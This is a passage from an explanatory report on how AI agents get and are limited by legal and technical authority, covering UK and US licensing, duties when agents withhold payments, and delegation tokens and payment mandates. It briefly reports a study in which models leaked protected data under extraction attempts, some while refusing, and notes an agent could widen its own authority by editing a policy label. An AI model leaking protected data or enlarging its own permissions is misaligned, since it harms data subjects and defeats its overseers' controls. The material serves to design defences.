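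The client's approval authorises the solicitors to act, but the solicitors remain accountable for the work. A builder who clicks "approve" lets the firm claim £6,000 from a customer. The builder can't tell whether the claim form names the right company, and the solicitors can't blame the builder if it doesn't.

In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with lawyers who had relied on authorities that did not exist. One solicitor had used research that the client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court still referred the solicitor to the SRA, because licensed lawyers are accountable for checking the material they put before a court, whoever or whatever produced it.

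*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* concerned how much reserved work a lawyer may leave to someone without a licence. In September 2025 the High Court held that a firm's unauthorised employee could assist a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. That would have been a problem for Garfield, because software cannot be authorised either. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2026, holding that an authorised lawyer may delegate the tasks involved if the lawyer remains responsible for them and properly directs and supervises the work.

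The appeal concerned human employees, but its reasoning also fits AI agents well. A solicitor who really directs and supervises the software is conducting the litigation. A solicitor who signs thousands of claims without looking at any of them would have difficulty relying on the decision. The amount of checking needed probably depends on the work. Checking a sample may be enough for standard reminder letters, but someone needs to read a disputed claim.

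### Named managers in finance

Financial regulators also license the firm, and in Britain they hold its managers personally responsible too. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK, such as advising on investments, without authorisation or an exemption. A customer who makes an agreement with an unauthorised business can usually refuse to perform it and recover any money paid. A start-up whose AI agent manages people's savings without the required authorisation could therefore have to unwind every agreement, including those that made money for the customer.

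Under the Senior Managers regime, regulators approve the people who hold a firm's most important posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

Suppose a firm's AI agent moves customers' pensions into needlessly expensive funds. The firm is responsible even if everyone there was careful. The manager may escape a penalty if they tested the agent, limited the funds it could choose and acted on early complaints, but probably won't if they let the technology department install it and asked no questions.

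The regime has no separate post for AI. In larger firms, the chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology, while the head of the business that uses the agent is responsible for how that business treats its customers. A firm should decide in advance which of them is responsible for the agent and record the decision in their statements. It is still unclear what counts as reasonable steps for a system that nobody can fully explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

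In the United States, firms that trade securities for customers must register and usually join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body. Its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, discussed AI agents separately from other generative AI. FINRA was concerned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the scope and authority that the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct what had happened. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do and access, record their actions and decide where a human must be involved.

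The report created no new rules. FINRA's existing supervision rule requires a firm to put a registered principal (a manager who has passed the relevant exams) in charge of each type of business. That principal is the obvious choice to supervise an AI agent. The rules fit less well if the agent recommends shares to customers on its own. A human who did this for a broker would have to pass an exam and register, and software can do neither. A cautious firm would have a registered person approve the recommendations.

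Investment advisers answer mainly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its staff said in 2017 that automated "robo-advisers" owe clients the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser, and must have a compliance programme suited to the way they work. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on predictive technology and conflicts of interest, leaving those general duties in place. The duties apply to the advisory firm rather than its software, so a client only needs to show that the firm put its own interests first, for example by setting the agent to prefer funds that pay the firm.

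### New legal roles for driving

Medicine, law and finance fit AI into existing roles, but for driving, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, creates new ones. Traffic law relies on a car having a human driver who can be prosecuted, and this no longer works if nobody is watching the road.

The Act lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to step in. The safety principles on which this judgment rests must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Authorisation can be limited to certain roads or conditions. Responsibility is then divided between three roles:

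- The **authorised self-driving entity** is the company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how the vehicle drives. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of meeting its obligations for as long as the vehicle is authorised.
- The **user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives.
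- The **no-user-in-charge operator** is a licensed company that oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be able to drive, and deals with problems such as a breakdown.

If an authorised car speeds on a motorway while its user-in-charge is reading, the user commits no speeding offence. The regulator can investigate the authorised entity, fine it and order it to correct the fault. If the car gives the user proper notice to take over and the user keeps reading, the user loses immunity when the notice period ends. The user remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

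Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so injured people do not first have to work out which company was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, since the government depends on them for much of what it knows about the vehicles.

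Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme so that companies could start small pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Someone using an ordinary driver-assistance feature is still the driver in law, even if the feature lets them take their hands off the wheel.

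| | Who holds the permission | What the system may do | Who answers for failure | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | A physician holds the licence; Doctronic has a waiver | Renew listed drugs | The company and, with some protection from discipline, the named physician | The state cancels the agreement or lets it expire |
| Garfield.Law | The firm | Take steps in small debt claims that the client approves | The firm and its named solicitors | The SRA adds conditions, revokes authorisation or takes over the firm's files and money |
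| UK finance | The firm, with approved managers | Work within the firm's permissions | The firm, and managers who fail to take reasonable steps | The FCA restricts or cancels the firm's permission, or withdraws a manager's approval |
| Driving in Great Britain | The authorised entity, and a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | Drive where and when authorised | The entity or operator; the insurer compensates first | The government suspends, varies or withdraws authorisation |

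### Licensing the system itself

Another option is to license the AI system itself. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues for this in medicine. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks such as reading one kind of scan. A language model can discuss almost any illness, so it is hard to test as if it had a single use.

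Under the proposal described in CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, a developer would obtain a licence for its base model. The licensing authority would set minimum performance standards and define the model's scope of practice, as it does for a nurse practitioner. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* adds that "digital boards" would hear complaints. The boards could put a system on probation, demand changes to the model, or suspend or revoke its licence. The public could look up any system they had disciplined.

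Such a licence would have advantages over Utah's agreements. A pharmacist could check one register instead of reading a separate agreement for each company. Utah also negotiates different terms with each company, so Legion needs 98% agreement and Nolla 95%. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook and favours common standards. According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also support the proposal and consider licensing especially important for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision.

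Regulators may be less keen. *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice* describes interviews with 12 pharmacy regulators in Canada and the United States, one of whom doubted that a regulator could ever supervise AI that works without a human, because "we can't be in the business of regulating machines, only regulating people". That describes present law, which could change. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal, raises two difficulties that new legislation would not remove as easily: deciding who is responsible for a licensed system, and finding regulators with enough expertise.

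Professional licences also rely on facts about people. An exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and the board assumes that someone who passes it after years of supervised training can manage the rest. Nobody can safely assume this of a language model, which may handle a rare disease well and then misread a date. A licence also assumes that the doctor seeing patients is the one who passed the exam, but a developer can replace a model overnight. A fault in a model may also affect everyone who uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

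A regulator could address some of these problems by licensing one fixed version, testing each update and requiring reports from actual use. Suspending the licence would stop every copy at once, which is more than a medical board can do about a bad habit common among human doctors. Discipline is harder, because losing a licence ends a doctor's career, while software has no career to lose and, without legal personhood, no money to pay a patient. Under the proposal, developers would become liable as their systems become more independent, so in practice the sanctions would act on the developer.

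The Automated Vehicles Act therefore seems a better model than a licence held by software alone. It requires approval of the vehicle, which a regulator can test, and it requires a company with money and continuing duties to answer for how the vehicle drives. A medical version would approve a particular system for particular drugs and patients, and name the company that must answer for each prescription. It would need better monitoring than a car does, because a collision is immediately obvious but a patient on the wrong dose may seem well for months. The company would have to track patients' outcomes as well as how often its physicians agree with the system.

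## Working out the limits and duties that follow from the source

The source of an AI agent's authority also determines what the agent may use that authority for and what the person affected can demand. If an agent withholds £400 from someone, UK law imposes different duties depending on whether the agent works for a shop, a company applying a contract, a benefits agency or an insurer. A few rules apply to all four, such as the data protection safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

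### A shop's refund clerk

A customer buys a washing machine for £400 and returns it a week later because it leaks. The shop's AI agent, which does the job of a refund clerk, withholds the refund.

The agent may do this only to find out whether the shop owes a refund and how much. Under section 20 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, the shop must pay without undue delay, and within 14 days at most of agreeing that the customer is entitled to a refund. According to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), if only a test can reveal the fault, the 14 days start once the shop has done the test and found the fault. The agent can therefore wait for an engineer's report. It cannot hold the money to push the customer towards a voucher, because the shop must make the refund by the original means of payment unless the customer expressly agrees otherwise.

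Section 20 does not require the shop to give reasons or keep records. Other consumer law forbids the shop to mislead customers, so any explanation the agent gives must be true. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces this law and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee. It advises shops to have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges about refunds, which is possible only if the shop keeps them.

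A customer who disagrees can complain to the shop and then bring a small claim in court. Which?'s *Consumer Rights Act 2015* recommends paying by credit card for the extra protection that section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act gives.

### A company applying an agreed clause

A delivery company promises a self-employed courier a £400 bonus unless, "in the opinion of the company", the courier damaged parcels through carelessness. The company's AI agent concludes that the courier did, and withholds the bonus.

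The governing case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd and another* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker, disappeared overnight in the North Atlantic in 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. After about four months, five investigators reported that suicide was the most likely explanation. A general manager relied on their report and refused to pay his widow.

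The court held that a party with this kind of power must use it in good faith and not arbitrarily or irrationally. It must take account of obviously relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. The judges also held, by three to two, that suicide was so inherently unlikely that the employer needed cogent evidence to find it had happened, and that the report did not contain enough. According to Clarkslegal's *Discretionary right in contract*, the widow received US$230,265 plus interest.

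The delivery company may therefore use its clause to judge whether the courier was careless, but not to save money after a poor quarter. If a manager simply adopts the AI agent's finding, the company's decision has the same gaps as the agent's inquiry, as happened with the investigators' report. The ruling concerns how a company reaches its opinion, so the courier can normally demand reasons only if the contract provides for them.

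The company still needs good records because, as RPC's *Supreme Court clarifies the limits on contractual discretion* points out, the other side will ask what material the decision-maker had. Drafts can matter too. The investigators' first draft did not mention suicide, and the trial judge took this as a sign that they had not considered it clearly proved. An AI agent's earlier drafts could be used against a company in the same way. The courier's remedy is to sue for the £400.

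Not every clause carries these duties. HCR Law's *When a lender can't just say no* distinguishes an absolute contractual right from a discretion, which involves an assessment or a choice between options. If the contract denied a bonus to any courier who missed more than five shifts, the agent would only have to count the shifts correctly. Even a clause that uses the word "discretion" may not carry the duties. Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty* (2026) describes a case in which the airline SpiceJet owed rent on two aircraft. The lessor had agreed to easier terms for returning them, but could cancel those terms "at [its] discretion" if SpiceJet broke the agreement. The court held that the lessor could decide for itself how patient to be.

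### A benefits agency

The Department for Work and Pensions uses an AI agent to withhold £400 of universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make this decision, but Counsel's *Good decision making* warns that it could still be unlawful if there is too little human oversight.

"Withhold" here could mean either that the agent decided the claimant is not entitled to the £400 or that it suspended the payment while the department looks into a doubt. The department can suspend a benefit only on certain grounds, such as a question about entitlement or evidence that the claimant no longer lives at the address they gave, and saving money is not one of them.

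If the agent decided on entitlement, the claimant has a right of appeal. Under the regulation headed *Notice of a decision against which an appeal lies* (2013), the department must give written notice of the decision and of that right. If the notice contains no reasons, the claimant has a month to ask for them, and the department must then supply them within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. The department's guidance, *Mandatory Reconsiderations*, requires the explanation to cover how the decision-maker reached the decision and what evidence and law they used. The department could not write this explanation if the agent stored only its conclusion.

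Shelter's *Ways to challenge a universal credit decision* explains that a claimant usually has to ask the department to reconsider first, normally within a month, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. A faulty notice can let the claimant skip the first step. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) quotes a ruling that a claimant could appeal directly because their online notice lacked the required information.

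If the agent only suspended the payment, the claimant cannot appeal, under the schedule *Decisions against which no appeal lies* (2020). The claimant can ask the department to revise the suspension at any time, or apply for judicial review. The agent's log must record which of the two acts it performed, because a claimant who receives the wrong letter may miss a deadline or try to appeal when they have no right to.

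### An authorised insurer

A thief takes a customer's £400 phone. The insurer's AI agent refuses the claim because the customer did not have the phone blocked, which the policy required after a theft.

The policy appears to allow this, but the insurer must also follow the conduct rules that come with its licence. The FCA's *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers* requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, and not to reject them unreasonably. In consumer policies, refusing a claim because the customer broke a condition is generally unreasonable unless the breach is connected to the circumstances of the claim. The Insurance Act 2015 separately limits an insurer's use of terms meant to reduce a particular risk. Failing to block a phone after it is stolen does not cause the theft, but the agent may withhold the £400 while it checks whether the policy covers the loss.

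The law firm Browne Jacobson describes a very similar dispute. The insurer warned of a "slippery slope" and argued that such conditions were standard in the industry. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, relied on the rule about connection and found the refusal unreasonable.

A refused customer can complain to the insurer and then to the ombudsman, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The FCA expects firms to deal with almost all complaints within eight weeks, and a firm that rejects a complaint must explain why. Since 1 June 2026, firms have also had to promise a written response within eight weeks when they acknowledge a complaint, according to Forvis Mazars' *Shaping the future of consumer redress*. A 2012 version of the insurance rules in the PRA rulebook included a warning that firms might need evidence of "how claims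 have been settled and why".

| | Shop (role) | Delivery company (contract) | Benefits agency (statute) | Insurer (licence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Check whether a refund is due | Apply the clause for the purpose the parties agreed | Decide entitlement, or resolve a doubt about it | Check whether the policy covers the claim |
| Procedure | Refund within 14 days of agreeing that it is due | Good faith; consider all obviously relevant matters | Written notice, if the decision is appealable | Prompt and fair handling, with guidance for the customer |
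| Reasons | Not under section 20, but any explanation must be true | Normally only if the contract provides for them | On request, if the decision is appealable | At the latest, when rejecting a complaint |
| Records to keep | Test results and messages | The evidence considered, including drafts | The type of decision, and the evidence and law behind it | How and why the insurer settled or refused the claim |
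| Challenge | Complaint, card issuer, small claim | Claim for breach of contract | Reconsideration, then tribunal; no appeal against a suspension | Complaint, then ombudsman |

### When several sources apply

Most acts depend on more than one source of authority. To refuse a claim, the insurer's agent needs all three of the following: the insurer's authorisation from the regulator, a policy term that allows the refusal, and a grant of authority from someone in the claims department. If the policy covers the loss, the agent cannot rely on a broad grant from the head of claims to refuse the claim. An agent whose only job is to answer questions also lacks authority to refuse a claim, even if the policy clearly excludes the loss.

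The agent may refuse a claim only if every source of its authority allows it. Suppose the head of claims lets it refuse claims of up to £250 without asking anyone, and another customer claims for a £400 phone stolen while unattended on a café table. The policy excludes unattended phones, and this breach is connected to the theft, so both the policy and the licence probably allow a refusal. But the claim exceeds £250, so the agent must still pass it to a person.

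Duties accumulate as well. If two sources set different deadlines for the same step, meeting the earlier one satisfies both. If one requires notice and another requires reasons, the agent must give both.

Consent under one source does not remove a duty that comes from another, unless the rule that creates the duty allows it. An insurer cannot avoid the rule about connection by having customers agree that any breach cancels their cover, because the FCA's *ICOBS 2.5 Acting honestly, fairly and professionally* forbids firms to exclude or restrict a duty they owe customers under the regulatory system. Section 20 does let a customer agree to another means of payment, so a shop may give a voucher instead of a card refund if the customer agrees. An agent that handles refunds should therefore record the customer's express agreement and not infer it from silence.

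### When two sources conflict

Suppose the head of claims tells the AI agent to refuse every phone claim in which the customer has broken any policy condition. The policy wording supports this, but the licence forbids refusing a claim when the breach has nothing to do with the loss.

The licence overrides the instruction, because the insurer has no permission to reject claims unreasonably and so the head of claims has none to pass on. The agent should assess the claims as before and report the instruction to the compliance department. The insurer should also build the rule into the system, so that a manager cannot override it by typing a new instruction. The opposite instruction, to pay claims under £500 even when the customer carelessly left the phone unattended, would be valid if the head of claims had authority to be generous, because the licence does not require insurers to refuse claims.

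In both examples the agent can obey every binding rule by paying. Sometimes an agent cannot obey every rule, because one source requires a payment that another forbids. This happened to the bank UniCredit, which owed aircraft lessors money under 12 standby letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay if someone else does not). UK sanctions against Russia prohibited the payments without a government licence. According to LexisNexis' *Russia sanctions suspend letters of credit payments pending OFSI licence* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the sanctions suspended the bank's duty to pay until it had a licence, and that a statute protected the bank because it had acted reasonably in not paying.

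A company whose AI agent meets such a conflict should likewise hold the money, tell the person why if the law allows it, and apply for any licence that would permit payment. It should not treat the debt as cancelled. If it is unclear which rule takes priority, the agent has to stop, because a person who can take legal advice and be held responsible for the result should decide which law to break.

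### Duties that outlast the agent's task

The duties that come with a task may continue after an agent finishes it. When the benefits department suspends a payment because of a doubt, it must pay the money once it is satisfied that the benefit is payable and no issue remains. If an AI agent suspends the £400 and closes the case, there may be nobody left to check whether these conditions have been met. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore make a named officer responsible for every open suspension.

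Data can carry duties in the same way. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines dataspaces, which are shared systems where organisations exchange data under negotiated agreements. An agreement may require the recipient to hide certain names, record where the data came from or delete it after 30 days. But the software connecting the two organisations mainly decides whether a transfer may take place. It does not change the data's contents, and its control ends once the data has left. An AI agent started for one job may no longer exist on day 30, but the organisation that signed the agreement still has to delete the data.

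As one remedy, the paper proposes a gateway between the AI model and its tools that turns the duties in the agreement into automatic limits. For example, the gateway removes protected fields from a document before the model receives it. The paper also proposes a rule that an AI agent may draft the policies that bind agents but may never publish them. A human has to approve each draft, and the approval covers only that exact text.

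Lee and Lee, who work for a Korean trade-data network, tested the gateway on certificates of origin, which show where goods were made. In all 105 cases with protected fields, the gateway removed the fields before the data reached the model. Without the gateway, the fields always remained in the data. This was inevitable because a written instruction to the model cannot change what a tool returns. The more informative tests used nine configurations of current models. With written instructions alone, the final answers revealed protected values in 56 of 219 extraction attempts, and one small open-weight model accounted for 47 of these. With the gateway there were no leaks, and the models did just as well on ordinary tasks. In a separate study, 27 of 52 leaks came from models that refused the request but quoted the protected value in the refusal.

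The gateway failed to protect values outside named fields, missing all seven that the researchers could check for in places such as free text. This is a serious limitation for an insurer, since a customer's account of a theft is mostly free text. The gateway did enforce deletion dates, reducing the number of expired documents that stayed readable from seven to none.

Another experiment supports the rule about publishing. The researchers made 90 separate edits to an agreement and checked the effect of each on 344,512 possible requests. Six edits changed only a label. One of these moved the recipient of the goods from the protected class of fields to a less protected one, so the duty to hide protected fields covered two names instead of three, although its wording stayed the same. A check that compared only the old and new policy texts missed all six. The insurer's agent could widen its own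 authority in this way if it could edit the list of breaches that count as "connected" to a theft. The researchers propose sending every change of label to two human reviewers, but they did not test whether reviewers would notice the problem.

The design leaves two gaps. It does not control ordinary messages between agents, so an agent can use one to pass on data it lawfully holds. The technology also cannot bind anyone who is not a party to the agreement. If the insurer sends the data to a repair company, the repair company has a duty to delete it only if a statute says so or the company has agreed.

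Duties attached to data can also conflict with duties to keep records. Suppose a data supplier requires the insurer to delete a location report after 30 days, and the customer complains on day 40. The insurer can usually meet both duties by recording what the report showed and how it affected the claim, then deleting the report. If the insurer will need the whole report, it should negotiate a longer retention period before the agent collects the data.

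### Should duties depend on risk instead?

One could object that focusing on the source of an agent's authority misses what matters to the person, who needs to know how much harm losing £400 will do and how likely the agent is to be wrong. On this view, duties should grow with the risk of the act, regardless of who performs it or what authority they have.

The law already accepts part of this argument. In *Braganza*, the court required stronger evidence for a graver and less likely finding. It also applied public law standards to a contract between two private parties, as Varuhas (2017) stresses in *Judicial review beyond administrative law*. Linklaters' *A Decade of Braganza* reports that Lord Leggatt, in a later case about Tesco's employment contracts, saw no conceptual reason why a power to alter a legal relationship should be unconstrained. If power over another person is the reason for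 these duties, it is hard to see why they should disappear when the power comes from a contract. But the SpiceJet ruling shows that courts still limit these duties, and Wilken (2026) describes a continuing debate between Lord Leggatt and Lord Sales in *A Constraint on or Protection from the Exercise of Contractual Discretions*.

The suspended benefit is a good test of the two approaches. Suppose the department's AI agent wrongly infers that a claimant has moved, and suspends £400 that the claimant needs for rent. Under the source-based approach, the first question is whether the department had a ground for suspension. If it did, the claimant has no appeal and no right to written reasons under the regulation on notices. The customer with the stolen phone, however, can take the insurer to an independent ombudsman, even though they may be able to buy another phone tomorrow. A risk-based approach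 would give the claimant more protection than the customer, such as a phone call before the suspension and a human review before the rent is due.

That is a real weakness in the source-based rules. Someone can lose their home during a suspension, so the usual defence that it is only temporary does not help them. Risk also reflects scale. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong withholds £40,000 from 100 people, although no single mistake exceeds £400. The CMA's guidance tells businesses to correct a faulty agent especially quickly if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

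But the level of risk does not determine who may withhold the money. A stranger who kept £4 of the claimant's benefit would pose little risk and still have no right to it. Risk is also harder to check in advance. The department can look up its grounds for suspension, but it may not know that this claimant has no savings, and an agent that sorts cases by amount might class £400 as trivial. A source-based duty also gives the claimant something definite to enforce, without an argument about how serious the risk was.

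The two approaches are compatible if the source of authority sets the minimum level of care and risk determines how much more to take. The department would first confirm its power to suspend and then have an officer check any suspension that could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The regulations neither require nor forbid that check.

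## Recording the grant so that others can check it

When the furniture maker's AI agent places an order, the merchant's ordering system needs to check the agent's authority in a fraction of a second, without consulting board minutes or telephoning the managing director. That authority is usually recorded in a token, a short piece of data that a trusted server signs digitally. Anyone with the server's public key can confirm that the server issued the token and that nobody has altered it.

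### One order, step by step

Suppose the purchasing manager wants the AI agent to order £1,800 of hinges through a merchant's website. With the OAuth standard, the order might go like this:

1. The manager logs in to the merchant's authorisation server, a program that checks users' identities and issues tokens.
2. The server displays the permission that the agent wants, and the manager agrees.
3. The server issues a token that identifies both the manager and the agent.
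4. The agent sends the token to the merchant's ordering system along with the order.
5. The ordering system checks the token and accepts the order if every check succeeds.

| Part of the token | In this example | What the ordering system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The merchant's authorisation server | Whether the signature matches this server's key |
| Subject | The purchasing manager | Whether this user has an account |
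| Actor | The AI agent | Whether this agent may act for users here |
| Audience | The ordering system | Whether the token is meant for this system |
| Scope | Place orders of up to £3,000 | Whether the order falls within it |
| Expiry | 5 pm today | Whether the token is still valid |

An ordinary OAuth scope is only a label, such as "place orders". To record the £3,000 limit, the merchant has to either use an extension called Rich Authorization Requests or store the limit in its own system.

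Two weaknesses remain. Anyone who holds a basic token can use it, so a thief could use it until 5 pm. A more secure version also requires the agent to prove that it holds a particular secret key. Also, if the manager cancels the grant at noon, the token's signature and expiry time will still look correct at one o'clock. The ordering system can check with the authorisation server that the token is still valid, which takes longer, or the server can issue tokens that last only a few minutes.

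### Acting for a user and impersonating one

An agent that has a token for one service may need another token for the next, for example to book a delivery after ordering the hinges. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how software can swap one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the specification.

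The new token can take two forms. In delegation, the token keeps the manager as its subject and identifies the agent in a separate "actor" field, so the delivery company can see that an agent booked the van on the manager's behalf. In impersonation, the token has no actor field. According to Token Protocol Explorer, a site that demonstrates these exchanges, nobody can distinguish such a token from one the user obtained personally. The delivery company's log would show that the manager booked the van.

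Delegation is much better for anyone who later has to judge an agent's authority. It also lets a company set a lower limit for the agent than for the manager, or block a faulty agent without locking the manager out.

The identity company Descope explains that a request containing only the user's token produces impersonation, while adding a token for the agent makes delegation possible. The second token does not guarantee delegation, because Token Protocol Explorer's example of impersonation also includes a token for the actor. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore inspect the token that comes back. Descope also describes a field called "may_act", which lists in advance who may exchange a token. The manager's token could list only the ordering agent.

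If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the token can record both, with the earlier actor nested inside the current one. But the standard treats earlier actors as history only, and a service should base its decision on the user and the current actor. The nested names are therefore more useful to an investigator than to a service deciding whether to refuse a bad request.

### A delegation that the user signs

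In ordinary OAuth the server signs the token, and the user only clicks "agree". South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user should sign the delegation as well. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that confirms who a user is, and has three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** is the one that people already use when they log in to one website through another.
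- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The **delegation token** authorises this agent to act for this user. It contains the scope, the expiry time and a way to check for revocation.

The delegation token also contains a hash of each of the other two. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, so nobody can attach the manager's signature to a different agent.

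Recording an agent's limitations can matter as much as recording its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The records include a specialist's video, which the agent cannot process, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone. If the token had shown that the agent could read only text, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

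South and colleagues also recommend that users define an agent's scope by resources, such as a folder or database, rather than by tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can then enforce the limits even when someone has tricked the AI model. For example, the user could write that an agent may edit the files for one project but not the financial folders. A language model would turn this into formal rules, and the user would check them before they took effect.

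That last check may be weak. A long set of rules is hard to read, and people who get too many approval requests start to accept them without looking. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work, so their paper offers a design but no evidence of how often the rules would match what the user meant.

With this design, users may have to log in separately for every service, and the company that confirms their identity can see which services their agents visit. An alternative is the verifiable credential, a signed statement that the agent can show directly to a service. This gives the user more privacy, but OpenID Connect has better-established tools for renewing and cancelling tokens.

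### Signed payment mandates

A token that allows an agent to place orders does not show that the user wanted a particular order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorised. When Google launched the protocol in September 2025, it distinguished a cart mandate, for a purchase the user has seen and approved, from an intent mandate, for instructions the agent carries out while the user is away.

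*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mandate contains a hash of the transaction's contents and is tied to a key. If a merchant changed the price from £1,800 to £2,800 after the manager signed, the hash would no longer match. The protocol also returns receipts, so both sides have a record.

An intent mandate gives weaker evidence than a cart mandate, because the manager signed only instructions and someone still has to decide whether the hinges match those instructions. A mandate could also authorise the same payment twice if the payment system does not record its first use. Blackburn and colleagues mention a proposal by Lan and colleagues to make each mandate work only once, even when several requests arrive together.

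### Checking relationships at the time of the request

A token's contents do not change after the server issues it. If an employee leaves a project at noon, a token issued at nine that morning may still open the project's files. *Overlaying Governance* avoids this by keeping a graph of the relationships between people, agents and files, and checking it at every request.

In the paper's example, Alice can view a project's design document. She delegates to a planning agent until one second before midnight, and the planning agent delegates to a reading agent. When the reading agent tries to open the document, the system looks for three things:

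- a person who may view the document;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent;
- an active session that places the agent in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs.

If Alice loses her access, a delegation expires or the session ends, the next request fails. Nobody has to find and cancel old tokens.

The paper proves that an agent can gain access only if all three conditions hold, and that adding agents to the graph leaves people's own access unchanged. These guarantees are useful, but they do not establish that Alice meant to pass on a particular permission. The published rules use the same delegation link for viewing and editing, so if Alice can edit the document, the reading agent may be able to edit it too, unless the designer adds a condition to prevent this.

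The researchers tested the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest of the 13 cases had 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. Each run had 1,000 operations. In the version with agents, one operation in five added a new delegation and session, and the rest were checks.

| | Result with agents |
|---|---|
| Median time for a check | Under 7 milliseconds in every case |
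| Median check, compared with no agents | Up to 32% longer |
| Average check, compared with no agents | Up to 2.2 times as long |
| Median time to add a delegation | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
| Memory, compared with no agents | 5% less to 20% more |

The average rose more than the median because a few checks in the larger models were slow. Even so, a merchant would hardly notice the delay. The version without agents ran checks only, so some of the difference may come from the extra writing. The tests included no attacks, so they support the claim that the system is fast enough but not that it stops misuse.

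### Checking the company's own record

The graph shows who may open a file, but it shows how much the purchasing manager may spend only if someone copies the company's spending limits into it, and that copy can go out of date. The ChainIT Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues describe, would check each transaction against the organisation's own current record of what employees and AI agents may do. Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, the company that developed the protocol.

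Each grant to an agent gets a permanent entry that contains:

- the person who made the grant, and the version of the company's record that allowed it;
- the agent;
- the purpose, suppliers and types of transaction;
- the limits for each transaction and in total;
- the start and end dates;
- the point at which a person must approve;
- whether the agent may delegate further;
- the conditions for revoking the grant.

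Changing or revoking a grant creates a new entry and leaves the old one in place. An investigator can then see what authority the agent had on the day it acted, even if the company has since reduced it. But an old entry cannot authorise a new payment, because the system always checks the agent's current authority as well.

In the paper's example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments to suppliers of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. The company also allows her to give a purchasing agent a much smaller authority. The agent may pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and may not delegate further. When it proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, the system does the following:

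1. It computes a hash of the exact payment, including the supplier, bank account and amount.
2. It checks the agent's grant, the company's current record and any other evidence the company requires, such as a recent sanctions check.
3. It reserves $3,800 of the agent's limit.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only.
5. The payment system computes the hash again from the instruction it is about to send, and pays only if the two match.

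The second hash protects against a common fraud, in which someone changes the supplier's bank details after a manager has approved the invoice. The new account number produces a different hash, so the old approval no longer applies.

The agent may also prepare a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, but Jane and a second approver must both approve that exact payment. Their approval does not raise the agent's limit. Each approver must also have their own authority to approve the payment, so approval from a colleague with a $10,000 limit would not count.

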